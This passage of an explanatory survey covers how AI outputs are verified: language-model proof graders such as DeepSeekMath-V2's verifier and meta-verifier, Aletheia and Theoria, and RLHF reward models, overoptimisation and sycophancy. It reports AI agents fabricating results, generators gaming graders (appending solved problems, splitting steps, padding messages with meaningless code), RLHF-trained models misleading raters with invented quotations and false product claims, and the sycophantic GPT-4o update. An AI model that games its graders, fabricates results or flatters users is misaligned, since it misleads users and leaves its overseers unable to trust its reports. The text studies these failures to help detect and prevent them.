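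The "real outcomes" in these experiments came from running computer programs, which takes seconds. The method is untested on outcomes that take months or years. A forecaster may also be able to influence the event it predicts, or the person who records the outcome, so Reddy M and Karmakar go too far when they write that reality cannot be gamed.

### What a low p-value cannot rule out

Error-rate calculations depend on an honest record of the experiments. A date stamp proves when someone filed a plan, but that person might already have seen the data, or have run ten experiments and filed a plan only for the one that worked. AI agents can also fabricate results. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found that Claude Code occasionally did so in its papers when its experiments failed. A log that the agent cannot edit would expose many such cases.

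The experiment must also measure what the claim is about. If one brand of cola came from the fridge and the other from a shelf, the woman could identify all 20 cups by temperature. The p-value would be about one in a million even if she couldn't taste the difference. AI agents make the same kind of mistake when they change a method, a dataset and a setting at once and credit the method with the improvement. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), hardly anyone independently audits agents' experiments for this mistake.

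The claim must also be able to fail the test. The survey describes AI-generated hypotheses that sound scientific but don't specify a comparison that would settle them. If the woman may explain away each wrong answer by saying the cola had gone flat, no result counts against her. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends rejecting any hypothesis that no experiment could distinguish from its rivals, before anyone spends money on testing it.

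Even a valid result may not hold under other conditions. The taster might fail with cans from another factory, and a drug that kills leukaemia cells in a dish may be useless or dangerous in a patient. According to Nature Asia, Co-Scientist's developers say its suggested leukaemia treatments would still need rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment.

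## Models that grade written proofs

Human experts can check a mathematical proof just by following the argument, but they read far too slowly to grade the thousands of attempts that a model makes during training. Lean cannot check the ordinary prose that most mathematicians write in, and a Lean translation may differ from the original, as Bastounis and colleagues found. Developers therefore use a language model as the verifier. It receives a problem and a written solution and returns a score, often with a list of the errors it found.

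### Right answers from wrong arguments

If a problem has a short answer, a program can compare it with an answer key. This doesn't check the argument. Here is a solution to the problem of writing 16/64 in lowest terms:

1. The digit 6 appears in both the numerator and the denominator.
2. Cancelling it leaves 1/4.
3. No whole number greater than 1 divides both 1 and 4, so the answer is 1/4.

The answer is right, but step 2 is wrong, since cancelling digits would also wrongly turn 16/62 into 1/2. Rewarding a model for this solution makes it a little more likely to cancel digits again.

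Proof problems usually have no short answer to compare with a reference solution. Every attempt to prove that *n*² + *n* is even for every whole number *n* ends with the same claim, whether or not the argument is valid. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained only on final answers often write invalid proofs and often accept wrong ones, even those with obvious flaws.

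Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI popularised trained verifiers in 2021, when they introduced GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design. The verifier is trained on solutions labelled right or wrong, and outputs a score between 0 and 1 estimating the probability that a new solution is right. Best-of-N sampling then keeps the solution with the highest score. A reward model fitted to human preferences works similarly, but learns from those preferences instead of correctness labels. If a verifier's labels are based only on final answers, a solution that reaches the right answer through an invalid step, such as cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4, is labelled right.

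In 2023 Lightman and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a verifier to score each step of a solution. Their labels for the steps of the solution above would be right, wrong, right. Scoring each step worked better than scoring only the final answer, but the labels were expensive. Human annotators had to supply 800,000 of them to cover 12,000 problems, according to *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025).

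### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to grade proofs

DeepSeekMath-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, both writes proofs and grades them. Its verifier gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or missing details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or gap. Three attempts at the problem about *n*² + *n* might score as follows:

| Proof | Score |
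|---|---|
| *n*² + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1). One of two consecutive whole numbers is even, so their product is even. | 1 |
| *n*² + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1), which is always even. | 0.5 |
| For *n* = 1, 2 and 3 the result is 2, 6 and 12, so it is always even. | 0 |

Under the instructions, a solution also can't get full marks if it cites a published result without proving it. That rule suits contests, but almost all research papers cite published results without proving them.

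To train the verifier, DeepSeek collected 17,503 contest problems and had an earlier model write proofs and revise them several times. Mathematicians scored a random sample of the proofs. The verifier wrote an analysis of each scored proof, ending in its own score *s*′, and received a reward of 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s* was the mathematicians' score. For example, it received 0.5 if it gave 0.5 to a proof they had scored 0.

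This reward depends only on the score, not on the reasons given for it. The verifier could give the third proof a 0 for miscalculating 3² + 3 and still earn the full reward, even though the calculation is correct. The proof's fault is that checking three cases does not prove the claim for the others.

DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, on analyses that mathematicians had graded. It judges whether the errors the verifier reports exist and justify the score the verifier gave. DeepSeek then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so an analysis with an invented error could receive no reward. On proofs kept out of training, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier produced these quality ratings, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings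 from it, so the true gain may be smaller.

The generator trained next, with the verifier's score as its reward. Shao and colleagues had noticed that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response tended to call the proof correct, even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded accurate self-assessment too. Each response contains a proof and the generator's own analysis of it, and earns

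0.76 × *s* + 0.24 × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × *m*.

Here *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s*′ is the generator's score for its own proof, and *m* is the meta-verifier's score for the generator's analysis. If *m* is 1, the rewards include these:

| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

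The generator gets a higher reward if it marks a failed proof as wrong than if it marks it as correct, and a higher reward still if it repairs the proof. But the formula rewards agreement with the verifier, which is not quite the same as honesty. If the verifier gives a wrong proof a score of 1, the generator can get the full reward by also marking it as correct.

As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and took experts longer to label. DeepSeek replaced the experts with repeated checks. The verifier writes several analyses of each proof. If an analysis reports an error, the meta-verifier examines that analysis several times, and the error is confirmed if a majority of the examinations find it real. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score. If no reported error is confirmed, the proof gets a 1. In unclear cases, DeepSeek discards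 the proof or sends it to an expert.

The resulting labels train the next verifier. In the last two rounds, they replaced human labels entirely, and they agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks. However, the procedure labels a proof as correct when the model finds no errors in it, so a proof with an undetected error becomes an example of good reasoning.

### The contest results

For the hardest contest problems, a single model wrote and checked the proofs. It started with 64 proofs for each problem and wrote 64 analyses of each proof. In every round it took the 64 best proofs and rewrote each in response to eight of its analyses, favouring analyses that reported an error. The search stopped after 16 rounds, or earlier if a proof passed all 64 checks.

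Mathematicians graded DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs for problems from three competitions. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four of six, plus part of a fifth, from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, both gold-medal results. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant.

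According to Shao and colleagues, the proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model usually identified the real faults in its own work. Repeated checks catch errors that the model notices only some of the time, but not errors it never recognises. The mathematicians' grades suggest that unrecognised errors were rare here, but the test covered 24 contest problems, similar in kind to the training problems.

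DeepSeekMath-V2 also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems. That comparison is weaker evidence because DeepSeek graded the proofs with its own verifier, which had supplied the generator's rewards.

### Aletheia on open problems

Contestants know that each problem has a fairly short solution, but researchers often don't know whether any solution is within reach. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) introduced Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system for research problems. A generator writes a solution, a verifier looks for flaws, and a reviser repairs them. All three are built on the Gemini Deep Think model and work in ordinary language. The cycle repeats until the verifier accepts a solution or the attempts run out. Aletheia can also search the mathematical literature.

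Similar loops had already solved contest problems using models with no special training. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes one that solved five of the six 2025 Olympiad problems with general-purpose models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.

The most informative test of Aletheia used problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe a run on 700 of them that a public database listed as open. Aletheia returned 212 solutions, and mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200, as *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems* also reports:

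| Mathematicians' verdict | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but only for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Five of the 13 problems in the last row had seemingly new solutions. The other eight already had solutions in the literature, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026).

More than two thirds of the solutions that Aletheia's verifier accepted were wrong. The verifier could still have been useful, because mathematicians had left these problems unsolved and few of the generator's solutions may have been right. If only 5% were right, a verifier that accepted 90% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones would produce about the same share of wrong solutions. But somebody still had to read more than 200 solutions to find 13 good ones.

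The 50 arguments in the middle row fail in a different way. They contain no false step for a verifier to find, but they answer a question, often a trivial one, that the wording allows and that Erdős did not mean, much as a correct Lean proof can prove the wrong theorem.

Aletheia did much better on FirstProof, a set of ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Aletheia solved six of the ten, according to a majority of the expert assessors. Its success rate per attempt was probably higher because every problem was known to be solvable.

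Both tests date from early 2026, and the generators have improved greatly since then. OpenAI has withdrawn only three of its October manuscripts, though this is weaker evidence than an expert reading of each manuscript would be.

### Text that fools a grader

Language models can write fluently even when their reasoning is unsound, so a grader may give a high score to a wrong solution that sounds convincing. *Generative Verifiers* gives an example from GSM8K. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and takes Netflix for $10, plus two other services at $10 each, with 20% off those two for taking both. The solution charges him $8 for the pair instead of $16 and concludes that he saves $42 instead of $34. A verifier that only outputs a score gave this solution 0.999. A verifier that writes out its reasoning before answering yes or no gave it 0.0015 on average over repeated checks.

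That is one chosen example, but the broader results are consistent with it. Choosing among 16 solutions with the reasoning verifier raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. On harder competition problems, the reasoning verifier matched the score-only verifier's best-of-32 result with about a sixth as many solutions.

Training is a harder test for a grader because each update makes high-scoring text more common. Rahman and colleagues saw generators exploit their grader in several ways. One generator learned to append an unrelated solved problem to its solution. The grader assessed the appended problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on real tests fell almost to zero. The team prevented this by giving no reward to responses with more than one final answer or with text after the answer.

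Scoring the steps created another loophole. In one version, 60% of the reward came from the overall verdict and 40% from the share of steps marked correct. A failed solution with one wrong step out of four would earn 0.4 × 0.75, or 0.30. Splitting the correct part into 19 small steps would raise this to 0.4 × 0.95, or 0.38, although the error would remain. The models learned to split their steps. Under a different formula, which divided the credit by the number of steps, they learned to pack the whole solution into one step.

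Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) report a similar failure in *Gaia2*, where an AI agent uses a simulated smartphone to carry out tasks such as finding the contact with the most calendar events. A language model judged the agent's answer messages. During training, the agent began to fill these messages with increasingly complex strings of code that contained no meaningful information, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to accept the messages. Adding a separate check on the style of the messages stopped the problem.

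Accepted attempts were also more often correct when the language model had less to judge. On 450 attempts that people had labelled, only 53% of those the model accepted were correct when it judged everything at once. This rose to 99% when ordinary code compared the exact details, the order of actions and their timing, and the model judged only flexible text such as the wording of an email. Written proofs have fewer parts that code can compare, so proof graders cannot fully adopt this approach.

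### Several graders and shared blind spots

Another remedy is to check each step several times and take the majority verdict. Rahman and colleagues had a language model check every step of about 64,000 solutions 16 times, then trained a smaller grader on the majority verdicts. The grader's F1 score, which here combines its accuracy on correct and on incorrect solutions, was 67.5, compared with 63.9 for a grader trained on single checks. The researchers also labelled 788 steps themselves. The majority verdicts agreed with their labels on 89% of these steps, and single checks agreed on 76%.

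Voting failed when one experiment rewarded the generator for matching the most common answer among its own 16 attempts. Accuracy improved at first but collapsed after 150 training steps, because the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time, and a wrong answer shared by all 16 attempts was scored as correct.

DeepSeek's training is less circular, but it also starts each new generator from a copy of the verifier, so the two probably share some gaps in their knowledge. The expert labels in the early rounds were the main protection against these shared gaps. Using different models as judges gives only limited protection, because the judges in Iyengar's competition data often accepted the same wrong answers.

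### Steps that carry a licence

In *Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026), one language model solves the problem in prose, and another rewrites the solution for the graders as a list of what is known and what remains to be found, updated step by step. Each step must be justified by a single citation, computation or fact given in the problem. Prover–verifier games have a related aim but train the generator to write for a weaker checker, whereas *Theoria* leaves the generator unchanged.

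Separate judges check each step, and the licence must account for every change to the list. Suppose a solution goes from *x*² = 3*x* to *x* = 3 by dividing both sides by *x*. A reader of the prose could easily overlook the assumption that *x* is not zero, which loses the solution *x* = 0. In Theoria the licence for this step is a computation, and Theoria allows the division only if "*x* is not zero" is already on the list. A rejected step goes back for repair a limited number of times. Theoria certifies an answer only if every step passes, and otherwise gives no answer.

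Saldivar and Slivinski tested Theoria on 185 expert-level questions with known answers. It certified 105 answers, and 96 of them (91.4%) matched the answer key. The model that wrote the solutions was right on 83.8% of all 185 questions. Two language models that rated each solution as a whole did just as well as Theoria. Of the 105 answers each model rated highest, 97 were right for one model and 98 for the other.

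Saldivar and Slivinski also give a figure of 100%, which treats all nine of Theoria's mismatches with the key as defensible disagreements. That is too generous, because their own panel of four AI judges sided with the key on one of the nine and reached no consistent verdict on six.

Theoria has a clearer advantage in catching particular kinds of error. In a second test, a program planted one error in each of 95 proofs, and GPT-5.5 did the grading under both methods:

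| Planted error | Proofs | Caught by Theoria's judges | Caught by one overall judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden assumption | 32 | 29 | 20 |
| Invented citation | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Arithmetic error | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 95 | 90 | 79 |

The theory behind Theoria predicts this pattern. A grader can see a wrong sum in any format, but can easily miss a hidden assumption unless every change must be justified. However, the errors in this test were planted, and errors that a generator makes on its own may be harder to find.

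The methods also fail on different questions, which makes them useful together. At least one of the three graders accepted a wrong answer on 15 of the 185 questions, but all three accepted the wrong answer on only two. When Theoria and one of the overall judges both had to accept an answer, 74 of 77 accepted answers were right with one judge and 82 of 86 with the other, but with either judge more than half of the questions got no accepted answer.

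Licences do not help if the first entry on the list is wrong. If the rewriting model reads "at most" as "at least" and the judge that checks the starting list misses the mistake, every later step can be valid even though the proof addresses the wrong problem. Aletheia's 50 answers to unintended readings are errors of this type.

### What a passing grade assumes

A passing grade is informative only if the grader can find the errors that the current generator makes. To establish that it can, experts have to read a sample of that generator's accepted proofs, as they did for Aletheia, and repeat this when the generator changes. Tests on planted errors or on an older model's proofs are not enough.

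The grader must also not make mistakes that the generator shares or can learn to exploit. A rising reward during training is no evidence of this, because the generator that appended a solved problem earned full marks while its real accuracy collapsed. Rahman and colleagues could see the collapse because their test problems had known answers. For proofs, the grader's marks have to be compared with those of human readers, or with the result of a Lean check where a faithful translation exists.

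One precaution is to use the grader's feedback to guide the generator but not to set its reward. In Zhang, Ma and colleagues' *STRIDE* (2026), a verifier criticises each step of a failed solution, and the generator tries again from points up to the first reported error. Only the final answer determines the reward. If bad feedback leads every new attempt to a wrong answer, all the attempts get the same reward and the generator learns nothing from them. But the method needs an answer key, so it does not work for most proofs. It would also give full reward to a solution that reaches the right answer through an invalid step, such as cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4.

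False acceptances do more harm when a system builds on earlier results. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes Danus, a system in which many AI workers share a collection of mathematical claims that a language model has reviewed. One false claim can invalidate every later proof that uses it.

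## Reward models trained on human preferences

No proof checker or answer key can determine whether a letter of condolence has the right tone or whether a summary keeps the important details. But people can usually say which of two letters they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses many such choices to train a verifier. Developers have used RLHF to train models that summarise, answer questions and act as general assistants.

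### From choices to scores

The verifier in RLHF is a reward model trained on comparisons. A language model writes two answers to the same request, and a human rater picks the better one. Developers then train the reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number instead of text, until it tends to score the chosen answers higher than the rejected ones.

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A scores *D* points more than answer B, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

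1 / (1 + exp(−*D*)),

where exp(*x*) means 2.718 (the base of natural logarithms) raised to the power *x*. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%.

Suppose A scores 0.5, B scores 1.0, and the rater picks A. The reward model had given that choice a probability of 38%. Training reduces the negative logarithm of this probability, which is 0.97 here and would be 0 for a prediction of 100%. The quickest way to reduce it is to raise A's score and lower B's by equal amounts, in proportion to how unexpected the choice was (1 − 0.38, or 0.62). Changing each score by the full 0.62 moves A to 1.12 and B to 0.38, which raises the probability to 68%. Real training takes much smaller steps and changes the model's internal parameters, so one comparison also shifts the scores of similar answers, which is why a reward model can score answers nobody has rated.

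The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged. There is therefore no natural pass mark, and a score of 3 means little without the scores of other answers to the same request. The generator doesn't have to justify its answer. The reward model takes the request and the answer as input and estimates how likely people are to approve.

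Two human raters typically make the same choice only 60–75% of the time, according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023). Raters' preferences can also be biased. When a test suite accepts wrong programs, its author has made a mistake, but a reward model that favours agreeable answers may accurately record what raters preferred, as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) points out.

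### Training against the score

The generator then trains to maximise

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − *λ* KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the average score *r* of the answers *y* that the trained model π writes to requests *x*. The second is a penalty for moving away from π₀, the model before RLHF. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of the natural logarithm log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) over the trained model's answers. It is zero if training has changed nothing, and an answer that has become ten times as likely contributes log 10, or about 2.3, to the average. The constant *λ* sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

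The optimal solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(*r*/*λ*) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If two answers are equally likely at the start and one scores two points more, the better-scoring answer ends up 7.4 times as likely as the other with *λ* = 1, and 55 times as likely with *λ* = 0.5.

The penalty is there because the reward model learned from the kind of answers the starting model writes, and its scores are less dependable on other kinds. A high score is good evidence of a good answer only if the trained model stays near the answers that people rated, and if the raters could tell good answers from bad ones and preferred what the developers want. Researchers have measured the effect of moving away from the rated answers most thoroughly, because they can do so without human raters.

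### A rare answer that scores too well

A reward model that scores almost every answer correctly can still lead to bad selections. Suppose the quality of a generator's ordinary answers is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model scores all of them correctly. But one answer in a thousand backs its claims with invented statistics. The reward model scores these answers 5, when their true quality is −5.

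On randomly chosen pairs, this reward model picks the better answer 99.8% of the time. Best-of-N sampling gives these averages:

| N | Chance that the N answers include invented statistics | Average score of the chosen answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.4 | −2.0 |

With up to about a hundred samples, choosing the one the reward model scores highest mostly yields better answers, but by a thousand it mostly yields answers with invented statistics. The score rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect the change.

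This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Researchers call the effect *overoptimisation* when the measure is a reward model.

Random noise in the scores would not by itself make quality fall. If each score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed around zero with equal variance, an answer with a score of 4 has an expected quality of 2. Picking higher scores still raises expected quality, but only by half as much as the score. For quality to fall, the scores must be wrong in a particular way among the highest-scoring answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give length as an example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If longer answers were always better among the rated ones, the reward model may score length itself, and the generator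 then writes very long answers to questions that need a short one. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments.

### How true quality rises and falls

Measuring overoptimisation with human raters would take a huge number of ratings, so Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used this "gold" model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models (the proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters) on its choices. They then optimised a generator against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

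They needed a measure of how far the optimisation had gone, and used *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-N sampling, the divergence follows from N alone:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

To see why, let *u* be the share of the generator's possible answers that score lower than a given one. Best-of-N makes that answer N*u*^(N−1) times as likely to be the result. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the chosen answers, which is log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log *u*. If there are no ties, the average of log *u* is −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. This is about 1.84 for 16 samples, 5.9 for a thousand and only 10 for sixty thousand.

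With the starting model's average set to zero, these curves fitted the gold scores:

| Method | True quality at distance *d* |
|---|---|
| Best-of-N sampling | *d*(*α* − *βd*) |
| Reinforcement learning | *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*) |

Here *α* describes the early gain and *β* how strongly the proxy's errors take over. The best-of-N curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With the invented values *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, the peak comes at *d* = 2, or about 150 samples, and the whole gain is lost at about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve from data up to N = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment up to 60,000, so its fit beyond N = 1,000 was a real prediction. The reinforcement learning curve probably fails close to *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite.

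Larger proxies had a lower *β*, which delayed the fall in answer quality. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Increasing the generator from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters made its answers better from the start, but their quality still peaked at nearly the same divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a safe divergence for one method is a poor guide to a safe divergence for the other.

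*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods that skip the reward model and train the generator directly on comparisons follow the same curve as reinforcement learning. GPT-4 judged the quality of the answers. Correcting for length did not remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse, which suggests that length was only one of the features that training exploited.

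These experiments treated the gold model's preferences as correct by definition, so they cannot show what happens when the judge is wrong. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation. They cite an early experiment with human raters in which a robotic hand learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. The gold model and the proxies also shared GPT-3's design, so their errors may be more alike than those of a reward model and a person. The generators of 2022 could not manipulate a reward model strategically. Gao and colleagues thought later ones might be able to, and warned against extending the curves to them.

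### How far more comparisons help

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of comparison data. Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. In their simplified model, where true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation *σ*, the improvement over the starting model can never exceed

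*σ* √(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}).

*K* is the KL divergence the developers allow, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that suit a given request.

The limit from *K* applies even with a perfect judge, because the best of N normally distributed answers improves only about as fast as √(2 log N). There is also a limit from *M*, however far the generator moves, because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers and, in this model, carry no information about any others. The best possible outcome is therefore to find the best of those 2*M*. In practice, *K* should grow in step with log *M*, since a smaller *K* wastes some of the data and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

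Additional data therefore brings very little improvement. If the improvement were exactly proportional to √(log *M*), doubling it would require raising *M* to the fourth power, for example from 600 comparisons to 130 billion.

The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Curves of the predicted form accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in peak quality, even when random noise reversed a third of the choices. A curve in √*M* fitted much worse, but one in log *M*, without the square root, fitted almost as well as the predicted form, and for the smallest proxy the two fitted too similarly to tell apart. The experiments therefore provide good evidence that returns diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. The judge was again a model, and the team reweighted or selected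 from answers it had already sampled instead of training generators.

### Raters who cannot check the answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs, then asked people to judge answers from before and after RLHF. Readers had three minutes per question and programmers had ten minutes per program, and both earned more for correct judgements. For the stories, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how the raters checked code.

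People approved of the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, while correctness barely changed. The researchers also looked only at questions that a model got wrong both before and after training:

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
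| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the story model supported its wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented quotations. The programs became harder to read, so raters relied on a few tests of their own, which wrong programs often passed. The raters spent slightly longer on programs written after training than on those written before it, so they had not become careless.

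In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for the story experiments and found that it cut each story so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the text. The reward model received none of the story. The generator could hardly learn to answer correctly and wasn't penalised for wrong answers, so it could improve only by becoming more persuasive. In reruns, it chose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

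They then gave both models the full stories, using a newer generator that could read them in full and reason before answering. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to guessing but the reward hacking did not return, so the newer generator or the other changes must account for part of the difference. They repeated only one of the three experiments, and without human raters.

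Wen and colleagues' figures for what people accepted still stand, but they describe training with a judge that cannot see the evidence, so they are a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. Wen told the critics that human judges in earlier work had also lacked the full story. Such judges are a reasonable model of some real raters, such as users who ask about a subject because they don't know it. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general risk that RLHF misleads people, and think it is plausible for future models.

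Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a shopping assistant in a similar position. The customer can see only a product's price, and the assistant may know whether it has the feature the customer wants. The researchers compared a Llama model before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction:

| What the assistant knew about the feature | Said the product had it, before RLHF | Said the product had it, after RLHF |
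|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three cases were equally common in the test, so when the assistant told a customer that a product had the feature, it knew this to be true 73% of the time before training and 39% afterwards. Training changed the model's claims much more than the probabilities it gave when asked the same question in multiple-choice form. Liang and colleagues conclude that RLHF made the assistant less committed to reporting the truth, not confused about what was true.

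### When people prefer agreement

Raters can also like an answer that they know, or could find out, is wrong. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to affirm what a user believes even when the belief is false. According to Shapira and colleagues, RLHF makes it worse if agreeing answers are overrepresented among the starting model's high-scoring answers. Under weak optimisation, the condition is that agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections.

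Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The starting model agrees 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this gap corresponds to raters who prefer agreement 73% of the time. The ideal solution to the RLHF objective agrees 40% of the time when the KL penalty weight *λ* is 1, and 65% when it is 0.5. Best-of-16 sampling agrees 97% of the time, because it corrects the user only if all sixteen answers do. A moderate preference among raters can thus lead a model to agree almost every time. But if the starting model never agrees with the false claim, neither method can make it agree.

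In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company completed the release on Friday 25 April, had recognised a problem by Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

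The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, and had made several other changes, including to how the model used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI thought that these changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the user feedback had probably amplified the shift. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI called its fuller explanation an early assessment and described no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

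Before the release, the standard evaluations looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the users' reactions were positive. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

The trial was a weak check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, namely whether people liked the answers. A model that has learned to please will do well on both. The testers had a chance of noticing the sycophancy because they were judging the answers against OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, which discourages it. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before each release and let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics are good.

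### Combining several reward models

Coste and colleagues tested a remedy for scores that go wrong far from the data. They trained five reward models on the same comparisons, differing only in their random starting values and the order of the data. The models tend to agree about answers like the rated ones and to disagree about strange ones, so disagreement is a warning. Suppose they score two answers like this:

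| Answer | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 5, 5, 5, 0, 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Choosing by the average picks B, which three of the models may be overrating. Both of the more cautious rules pick A.

The experiments followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter model as the judge. In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 answers, using five reward models improved final quality by about 30% over using one. The improvement was about 75% when the researchers reversed a quarter of the comparisons to simulate disagreement between raters. The cautious rules led to no overoptimisation in either case, but the plain average still led to some with the noisy data.

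In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, and the generator then improved much less. The smaller improvement fits with Gao and colleagues' earlier observation that a stronger penalty worked like stopping the training early and did not raise the quality reached at any given KL distance.

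Running five large reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a version that needs less, using one model with three separate output layers that each produce a score. This model reached about the same quality as three full models.

None of this helps when all the reward models share a fault. If raters prefer to hear that they are right about the Great Wall, five models trained on their choices will all learn to reward answers that agree with the user, so there will be no disagreement between the models to penalise.

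### Fresh comparisons

Developers can also stop from time to time, have people compare the generator's latest answers, and fit a new reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their curve. If training covers the distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, each with a new reward model, each round contributes (*d*/*k*)(*α* − *β* log(*d*/*k*)). The total is

*d*(*α* − *β* log *d* + *β* log *k*),

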